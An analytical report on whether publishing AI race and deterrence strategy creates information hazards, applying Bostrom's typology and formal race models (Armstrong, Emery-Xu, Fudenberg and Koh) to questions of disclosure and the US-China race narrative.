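# Information Hazards in Publishing AI Race and Deterrence Strategy

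## What is an information hazard, and which kinds can a strategy paper create?

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The familiar examples come from biology and weapons research, where someone could use a gene sequence or a bomb design to do damage. The idea also applies to writing about AI strategy, which discusses how close states and companies are to building very powerful AI, what the leader could do with its advantage, and how rivals might stop the leader.

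Strategy papers rarely contain blueprints, but analysts still have to decide what to publish. Suppose an analyst at a policy institute concludes that a country behind in AI could overtake the leader with computers it already owns, and that the leader's AI project has weak points at which a rival could sabotage it. If the analyst publishes the paper, officials at home may repair the weak points. Officials abroad may learn where the weak points are, suspect that the other side is planning an attack, or decide that they should start racing. The analyst can publish the whole paper, publish part of it, send it to a few people, or withhold it.

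### Races, decisive advantages and sabotage

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an AI race as one in which states and companies develop powerful AI rapidly because they perceive geopolitical, security or commercial interests in doing so. Because perception is enough, a government can race against a competitor that is making no progress. Racing makes the parties less able to act cautiously, do the research needed to keep their systems under control, or notice signs of danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from such competition at 16.6 percent, with a confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6.

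In American writing, the opponent is usually China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

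The AI race differs from ordinary commercial rivalry because its prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Advocates of racing seldom use it, the researcher Mateusz observes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, but they mean much the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Bostrom's term became popular in Washington policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly, and the three ideas developed into a strategy of stopping China from reaching AGI first.

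Mateusz separates several claims that such writing tends to treat as one. A reader can accept the first and reject the others: that an AI able to confer a decisive advantage is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build the AI soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best bet even if China responds by trying too.

A compute overhang is existing computing power that a better algorithm or the end of a pause in development could suddenly put to much more effective use. It would let the analyst's laggard overtake the leader without buying new chips.

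Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an action by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences. In deterrence by sabotage, a state refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project through cyberattacks or an attack on its data centres. One such proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

### What the definition covers

Bostrom's full definition includes the "potential dissemination" of information, so a draft on a shared drive can be a hazard before anyone publishes it. The definition also requires only a risk of harm, so, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to suspect harm, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", because otherwise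 all biological research would count as an information hazard. The group also says that people often misuse the term by restricting it to knowledge that harms the person who acquires it.

Whether information is a hazard can depend on whose interests are considered. Bostrom notes that information that helps the police arrest a criminal is good for the public but a hazard from the criminal's point of view. Much strategic information is like this. If Chinese officials learn from an American paper how to protect their laboratories, Washington and Beijing will judge the paper differently. Other harms fall on both sides. Neither gains from a war that begins in a misunderstanding, so an analyst can worry about that risk without favoring either country.

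Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogues ways knowledge can cause harm, but he does not estimate how often it does or weigh the harm against the benefits. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

The catalogue classifies each information hazard both by how the information travels and by its effect. Information can travel as specific data, a general idea, a template for imitation, or a signal about the sender, and also by drawing attention or through vivid presentation. It can strengthen an adversary, upset norms and markets, mislead people who hold false beliefs, spoil valuable states such as suspense or innocence, disrupt computer systems, or speed up the development of dangerous technology. A stolen weapon design, for example, is a data hazard because it travels as specific data and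 an enemy hazard because it can strengthen an adversary.

Eight of Bostrom's types are closely relevant to AI strategy. His own examples come mostly from weapons, biology and everyday life, so the applications below are this report's unless attributed to a named author.

### How the information travels

An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. A prepared developer can work out the rest, and showing that a bomb works makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. The equivalent in the analyst's paper is the statement that a laggard could catch up through better algorithms instead of more chips. The statement includes no algorithm, but it might still lead a government that thought its chip shortage ruled out catching up to move money and people into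 algorithm research. It is unclear how many governments still think that, since Rendall and colleagues have already written that algorithmic improvements will probably let actors develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

Repeating an idea that is already public can still be harmful, because it may draw an adversary's attention to it. Bostrom explains this attention hazard by noting that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to find out which would work best. People who worry publicly about one of them narrow that search. If a country talks constantly about defence against viral attack, an enemy may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives. The better defenders become at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

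In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", in a message that appears in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case involving a state. When Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers saw a use for them, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War.

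A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI project also has many options, from stealing software to blocking the supply of chips. If an analyst ranks them by cost and likely effect to help defenders set priorities, an attacker can use the same ranking. How much this matters depends on who reads it. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few highly capable adversaries will probably discover an easy idea for themselves, so sharing it mostly helps defenders, whereas a large number of less capable adversaries may never discover it unaided. On that reasoning, American or Chinese intelligence services would learn little from the ranking, while a small state or a criminal group would learn more. The Japanese case is a reason not to rely too heavily on this reasoning, because Japan was able to run its own weapons programme, yet the protocols still influenced its view of what such weapons were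 worth.

Secrecy can backfire, because a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea shows an adversary that it has value. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn especially about secrecy that comes late. A public dispute over whether something should have been published spreads it further, shows malicious readers which approaches experts fear, and rewards authors who want notoriety. If the analyst's institute posts a chapter on sabotage and withdraws it a week later under protest, copies will survive and readers will know which chapter to look for.

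Information also spreads through imitation. Bostrom's template hazard covers bad role models, and he groups with them the processes and organisational structures that a competitor can copy. The commission's call for a new Manhattan Project offers such a template, a single national programme with public money and a defined end point. Another government can copy that structure without learning anything about AI. Mateusz considers a symmetric Chinese project a possible reply to an American one, though he has in mind a reaction to the threat as well as a copied design.

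A signaling hazard arises when the audience learns something about the sender. In Bostrom's example, serious academics avoid subjects that attract crackpots because working on them looks flaky, so important questions go unstudied. Analysts who write about superintelligence run a similar risk, since Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss the subject as science fiction. The hazard is more serious internationally. If an analyst used to work for a defence ministry, or is funded by one, foreign readers may treat a discussion of sabotage as evidence of what the ministry is planning, even if the paper carries a disclaimer.

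### What the information does

Information is an enemy hazard if obtaining it would make an adversary stronger. Research can create this hazard well before publication, because others may steal or observe what a country learns. Bostrom suggests that the United States might refrain from aggressively developing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies unusually heavily on electronics and its adversaries would therefore benefit more from such weapons. Sabotage of AI may have the same asymmetry. A country whose AI industry depends on a few very large data centres has more to lose from good public analysis of how data centres fail than a country with little AI to disable.

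Information can also create a commitment hazard, the risk that obtaining it weakens an actor's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot judge when to swerve, so an opponent who sees the blindfold has good reason to give way.

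Threats between nuclear powers can depend on ignorance in much the same way. Few would believe a threat to launch a nuclear first strike against another major power, because carrying it out would do too much harm to the state that made it. A state can more credibly threaten to take steps that merely raise the chance of nuclear war, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose side A learns how it would behave in a crisis, and side B knows that A has learned this but doesn't know the answer. B can reason that A would be unlikely to provoke a crisis that A knew would end in nuclear war. If A threatens to provoke one, B can infer that A probably knows it will not escalate. B is then less likely to yield, even without finding out what A learned.

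The same reasoning applies to deterrence by sabotage. A government may hope that its rivals will hold back from a dash for dominance because they cannot be sure how it would react, and a careful public study of its likely reaction removes some of that doubt. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from an ostensibly harmless activity. A rival that read this could take the threat less seriously, although it could also be deterred by their further judgement that either country might still risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

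A norm hazard is the risk that true information will do harm by changing expectations that many people share. For example, honest people prosper in a society with little corruption but lose out in a corrupt one, so learning how others behave can lead such a society to become corrupt. Similarly, if AI companies test their systems carefully because they expect their competitors to do so, an accurate report that one of them has stopped may persuade the rest to stop as well.

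The tipping can happen on very little evidence. In another of Bostrom's examples, hundreds of motorists driving to a festival reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each has a private hunch with a two in three chance of being correct. The first two cars turn right. The third driver's hunch is to go left, but he reckons the chance that both earlier drivers are wrong (one in nine) is smaller than the chance that he is (one in three), so he follows them. Everyone behind him does the same. The whole crowd therefore has a one in nine chance of getting lost, whereas in thick fog, where nobody could see the car in front, about two thirds would have arrived. Governments that come to believe in a race because two other governments seem to believe in it are in the same position as the later drivers, and so are think tanks that cite one another.

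A recognition hazard arises when an arrangement depends on nobody openly acknowledging something that everyone involved already knows. Bostrom's example is two gentlemen in a small room, one of whom breaks wind. Both can carry on as if nothing had happened until somebody mentions it. Similarly, states may tolerate some espionage against their AI companies as long as nobody acknowledges it publicly. An analyst who names the intruders in a published paper might tell neither government anything new, but could still oblige one of them to retaliate.

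### Claims that are false, or not yet true

Bostrom restricts his typology to true information because, he says, many of the ways false information does harm are obvious. This restriction causes little difficulty for a gene sequence. But a strategy paper consists largely of forecasts and guesses about other people's intentions, and when it is published, neither the author nor the readers can be sure which of them are true.

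In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and as a precaution they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, when other laboratories received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings on both how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. Meanwhile, the precaution had limited the number of groups that could look for a treatment.

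The claim that "the rival is racing" is even harder to check. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they saw no obvious attempt to beat the United States to superintelligence in China's public words or conduct. They also did not find the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mateusz came to a similar view in early 2025, based on evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in specific applications of AI. He also reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the commission cited no evidence for the intentions it attributed to Beijing. None of this proves that China isn't racing, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

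If these writers are right, the claim that China is racing is false, so any harm from publishing it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, though the harm may still be large. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI, mistakenly in his opinion, helped persuade the White House that the technology was critical to national survival, and so made the government want what they feared. Marcus qualifies part of this explanation with "perhaps", which is justified because AI companies were also making large promises to the same officials.

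Bostrom also sets aside utterances that do harm because the speaker performs an act by speaking. When a dictator proclaims "Invade that country!", the deaths that follow result from the order, not from anybody's learning a fact. Strategic writing is often partly description and partly act. The commission's report described the competition with China and advised Congress to fund a programme to win it. When President Trump declares that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so, he is reporting a ranking and announcing a policy. Foreign officials can learn something from such statements even where the description is wrong. They can learn, for example, that an official American body has called for a race, which is true whatever China is doing. To that extent, the harm falls within Bostrom's typology as a signaling hazard.

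The most awkward case is the self-fulfilling forecast, a prediction that becomes more likely to come true because people believe it and act on it. Suppose an American author writes that China is racing when it is not, and American officials believe it and start a crash programme. If Chinese officials then decide that staying out is too risky and start their own, the author's claim becomes true. Mateusz fears that Congress could trigger this sequence by following the commission's advice, and Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published an anthology on the arms-race framing. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports its contributors' warning that the framing's power comes less from its accuracy than from its ability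 to become self-fulfilling. These warnings do not establish that an American publication has already changed Chinese policy. Nor has Washington raced single-mindedly. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips.

Bostrom discusses self-fulfilling prophecies under norm hazards, but in his examples belief and behaviour already support each other, as when motorists drive on the right because they expect others to. A forecast of a race can start out false and become true because people act on it, so an author who checks only whether it is true may get one answer before publication and another a year later. A forecast can also become false because people believe it, as when a warning that a laggard is about to overtake prompts the leader to act.

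### Informing, directing attention and changing expectations

Broader categories than Bostrom's are easier to use for strategic writing. An author can inform a rival, direct attention, or change expectations, and each of these requires different evidence.

An author informs a rival by publishing something the rival did not know and would not have discovered soon without the publication. Many idea hazards and enemy hazards cause harm this way. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle, in which a piece matters more when few others are missing and when it is the hardest to find. A new method for getting much more out of old chips might be such a piece, unlike the observation that chips are important.

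A strategy paper can create an information hazard without revealing anything new, by leading readers to prioritize a fact they already knew or could have found in an afternoon. Showing that the material was already public therefore does not resolve the concern. It is more useful to know how many people were discussing it, and who they were.

A strategy paper can create a hazard by changing what readers expect others to do, even if its claims are old or false. Norm, recognition and commitment hazards mostly work this way, as do many signaling hazards. Readers of AI strategy are particularly open to this influence because they have little to check a claim against. AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues remark, and measurements of what it can do are imprecise. Accurate information can also change expectations, though not always for the worse. In the formal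 model of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public knowledge of each competitor's capability makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead in performance strongly raises the chance of winning.

The analyst's paper could do all of these things in different places. A technical appendix on old hardware might inform a rival, and a ranked list of weak points would direct attention to them. An opening sentence announcing that the race had begun would create expectations. An editor worried about hazards would probably cut the appendix, though a minister would probably have skipped it and read the opening sentence.

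## Is a race more dangerous when rivals know how close they are?

A technical appendix on old hardware, like the one in the analyst's paper, could help two governments estimate how far apart they are. That could make a race safer or more dangerous. A government that learns it has a long lead can be more careful, while one that learns its rival is just behind may skip safety tests. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled an AI race and concluded that knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that a race is usually more dangerous when each side knows only its own capability than when each also knows its rival's.

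### A race without luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms everyone.

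Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The less capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works. Enmity measures how much worse a rival's win is for a team than its own win. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

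The model has three information conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. Each condition is solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

When two teams have public information, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the other team to overtake. Call the leader's safety level *s* and the gap in capability *d*. If the trailing team accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the trailing team's expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). To overtake, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff.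 Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* / enmity.

This matches the paper's result, in which the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1, which is complete safety. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance. If the leader chose 0.5 with a gap of 0.1, the trailing team could expect a payoff of 0.25 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. Two teams of equal capability take no precautions at all.

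Private information changes which teams take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, whoever its rivals are. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by (1 + enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas. The capability range is the highest capability a team can have. When it is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

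| Enmity | Capability range | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and the capability range are both low. In the top row, making every team's capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, is therefore too simple, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper.

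The capability range matters because the danger arises in different circumstances under public and private information. Under public information, it comes from a close race, and the chance of one is roughly inversely proportional to the range. Under private information, it comes from a weak winner. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of the range.

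More competitors usually raise the risk. With public information, an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent. A strategy paper that persuaded a third government to join the race could therefore do harm even if the first two learned nothing from it. With private information, however, extra teams reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

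An analyst could help end complete ignorance but can't restore it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A government could read a study of compute overhangs and learn what its own chips can do. The race doesn't become safer in either model when everyone learns their own capability.

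### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider two states and keep the same choices and payoffs, but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. They use a contest function, a formula that turns scores into chances of winning. For two states it simplifies to

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

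where the lead is the state's score minus its rival's and *m* is decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 percent at 5 and 98 percent at 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Decisiveness describes how reliably the better performer wins a race. It is different from a decisive strategic advantage, which is something the winner gets. A race to build a slightly better tank could be highly decisive even though the prize is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching among many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving on an existing technology.

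Luck keeps two equally capable states that know they are equal from cutting their safety level to zero. Suppose one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount times *m*/4, where *m* is decisiveness, and winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times enmity. But its own AI becomes less safe, which matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2 / (*m* × enmity), and the states choose complete safety if that is above 1. At an enmity of 0.5, they take every precaution up to a decisiveness of 4. Their safety level is 0.8 at a decisiveness of 5 and 0.2 at 20.

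Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues graph an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, where public information becomes riskier once decisiveness rises above about 6. At that level, a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 percent of the time.

Public information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the leader is comfortable and the laggard has little hope of catching up. States that discover a narrow gap cut their precautions sharply. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner. When luck plays a big part, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners on safety, so they become much more careful. States that know only their own capabilities adjust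 more slowly. A weak state doesn't know whether its rival is strong or equally weak, so it keeps cutting corners, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

High decisiveness alone does not make public information more dangerous. In the top row of the table, luck plays no part, and public information is still safer. Even with the enmity and capability range that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, also without luck, give a risk of about 49 percent with or without public information. In that example, public information therefore does the most harm somewhere between moderate and unlimited decisiveness.

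*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 draft of the paper, explains the disagreement most clearly. It attributes it to two extreme assumptions in the earlier model: that the best performer is certain to win, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The main version of the 2023 model drops only the first, so that assumption accounts for the different conclusion about information. Dropping the second as well makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be weaker and less careful, and each state relies partly on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

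Their case for including luck is fairly convincing for AI. They note that progress can come from more computing power or from several kinds of better algorithm, so no single measure of performance is enough to tell who will win. But luck may matter less late in a race, and they conclude that public knowledge is helpful early on and private knowledge is safer in the final stages. Publishing an accurate comparison of American and Chinese AI could therefore make the race safer at first but more dangerous a few years later.

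A narrow gap between rivals may not always be more dangerous than a wide one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which the race develops over time. In that model, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state racing because it wrongly thought it was behind, and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have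 prevented the race.

The dates only partly support them. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead. The case is still relevant to publishing, because the Soviet claims were public and false. The model doesn't include false claims, since its states either know a rival's capability or don't.

The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a public demonstration by a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he raised it after the launch in October 1957, and the United States put up its own satellite the following January. This fits the prediction that close rivals who can see each other's progress will hurry. However, the cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

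### From facts about capability to beliefs about the race

Both models describe what happens when states learn facts about capability. Strategy essays contain some such facts, but they are mostly meant to persuade readers that a small lead will settle the race, that the rival's victory would be terrible, or that the prize is enormous. In the models, these are fixed features of the race that everyone already knows. What follows is therefore an inference from the models, not one of their results.

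In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information race, a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give a 20 percent chance of disaster. If an essay persuades both teams that losing would be twice as bad, enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, persuading two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.5 that decisiveness is 10 rather than 5 has the same effect. Neither example involves new information about anyone's capability.

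Claims about what the winner gains affect how dangerous a race is by changing enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because losing the technology would badly damage a state's security. Essays claiming that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage appeal to the second reason. Rendall and colleagues think that worry about such an advantage could lead otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not confer a decisive advantage, because the other countries might catch up and could at least jointly avoid domination. An essay that convinced both sides that AI confers no such advantage would lower enmity, which never makes a race more dangerous in either model.

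Essays also describe the rival's attitude to risk. In an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. States that care less (they have autocracies in mind) take fewer precautions, and more careful rivals respond by taking fewer too. By the same reasoning, an American essay that portrayed Beijing as reckless could make American developers less careful, whether or not the portrayal was accurate.

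There is some historical evidence that beliefs about decisiveness matter. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American national income by 1944, and the project went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to a growing belief that the race was decisive. Fear of Germany was surely important too, and the two effects can't be separated in this example.

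The same authors warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk. They cite excitement about large language models when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Language models have since improved much faster than those experts expected, so the example also shows how hard it is to recognize hype in advance.

They leave differing beliefs about decisiveness to future research, but suggest that a state may cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe this itself. If so, an essay could do harm without persuading any official at home, if those officials thought that foreign officials had read and believed it.

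### Models that include beliefs

Some newer models come closer to what essays do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when pausing superintelligence development would be in two states' interests. Their model uses the same kind of contest function, with an uncertainty parameter equal to one divided by decisiveness. In it, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI.

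In their formulas, a state's willingness to pause depends heavily on the prize for winning. If two states are equally capable, decisiveness is 10 and the winner takes everything, each prefers to join a pause only if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. This threshold falls to 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. Halving decisiveness, with the winner still taking everything, lowers it by about as much. These figures assume that the other state will also pause. If a state expects its rival to race, the threshold rises to about 8.9 when the winner takes everything and decisiveness is 10.

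Roussel and colleagues emphasize that states act on their perceptions, but their model treats the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leaves beliefs for later work. They mention that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. Roussel and colleagues also conjecture, following Armstrong and colleagues, that uncertainty about the gap between two states would make a pause easier to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this conjecture when luck matters a lot.

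*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines beliefs about enmity. In its signalling games, one state privately knows whether it would violate another's sovereignty if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, and it wants to show that it would hold back. If well-connected American analysts publish an essay calling for dominance over China, Chinese officials will have less reason to believe American assurances.

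In another group of models, competitors can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Once the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. They stop if they can see each other's decisions immediately, but if the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

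Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may be irrational and never stop, whatever happens. Trust is each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. An essay arguing that the other side will never stop is an attempt to lower trust in this sense, although it would have to be remarkably persuasive to lower it that far. With their illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for real companies, and a moderate speed of detection, trust counts as low only below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms might stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

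Faster detection does not always help. If trust is about 8 percent in the same example, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the delay is somewhat shorter, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Once the delay falls below about 0.6 units, a firm does better to stop first and rely on the other to follow.

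Disclosure is more clearly beneficial in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, firms can slow down and speed up again, and they try to keep pace with progress in safety research. Rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before anyone reacts, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races unnoticed for a year gains a lead equal to half a year of progress at top speed. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race even if disclosure is prompt, and when it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay. At intermediate risk, they can hold back only if the delay is short, so both firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

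Armstrong and colleagues could not find this benefit because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another. But the benefit depends on accurate observations. In the strategy that sustains restraint at intermediate risk, a firm slows down only while everything it has seen suggests that its rival is doing the same, and otherwise races at full speed. Evaluators who confirm that a rival is holding back would help sustain this restraint, but a published claim that the rival is secretly racing could end it, even if the claim were wrong.

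## Do published claims of a decisive advantage harden the race?

In the models, a claim about a rival can do harm as soon as a competitor believes it. In practice, a published claim of decisive advantage hardens the race between the United States and China only if influential people read it and change their minds, their government changes its policy as a result, and the other government notices and races harder. Any of these steps can fail. They can also appear to have happened when they haven't, because a government may have held the belief already, or may have chosen the policy for commercial reasons and used the argument to justify it afterwards.

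A rival's response depends on what it thinks it could gain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better whatever the other country does, so news about the other's plans makes no difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument, partly because racing raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt the winner too.

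Suppose this risk cuts the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. A country then does best to race if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above one in three, and to hold back otherwise. An essay that raised its estimate from 20 to 40 percent could lead the country to race.

Concern about AI race rhetoric predates ChatGPT. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the rhetoric as a risk separate from that of an actual race. They also accepted that it reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

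### "Situational Awareness" and its readers

Critics most often blame "Situational Awareness" for hardening the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under control, published the essay in June 2024. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* summarized the 165-page essay soon afterwards. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from existing trends and found it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he predicted that vastly superhuman systems would quickly follow. He warned that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and he expected superintelligence to become the most important defence project in the United States.

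He argued for racing partly on safety grounds. As Rendall and colleagues explain, he wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could use some of that time to make AI safe at the most dangerous moment. A lead of a year or two might allow six extra months of safety research, whereas a lead of a month or two would allow almost none. Washington could then use its position to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China might start a preventive war before the United States got that far, and an American government that had won the race might not care much about a safety regime. It might also use the technology to rule at home as a dictatorship.

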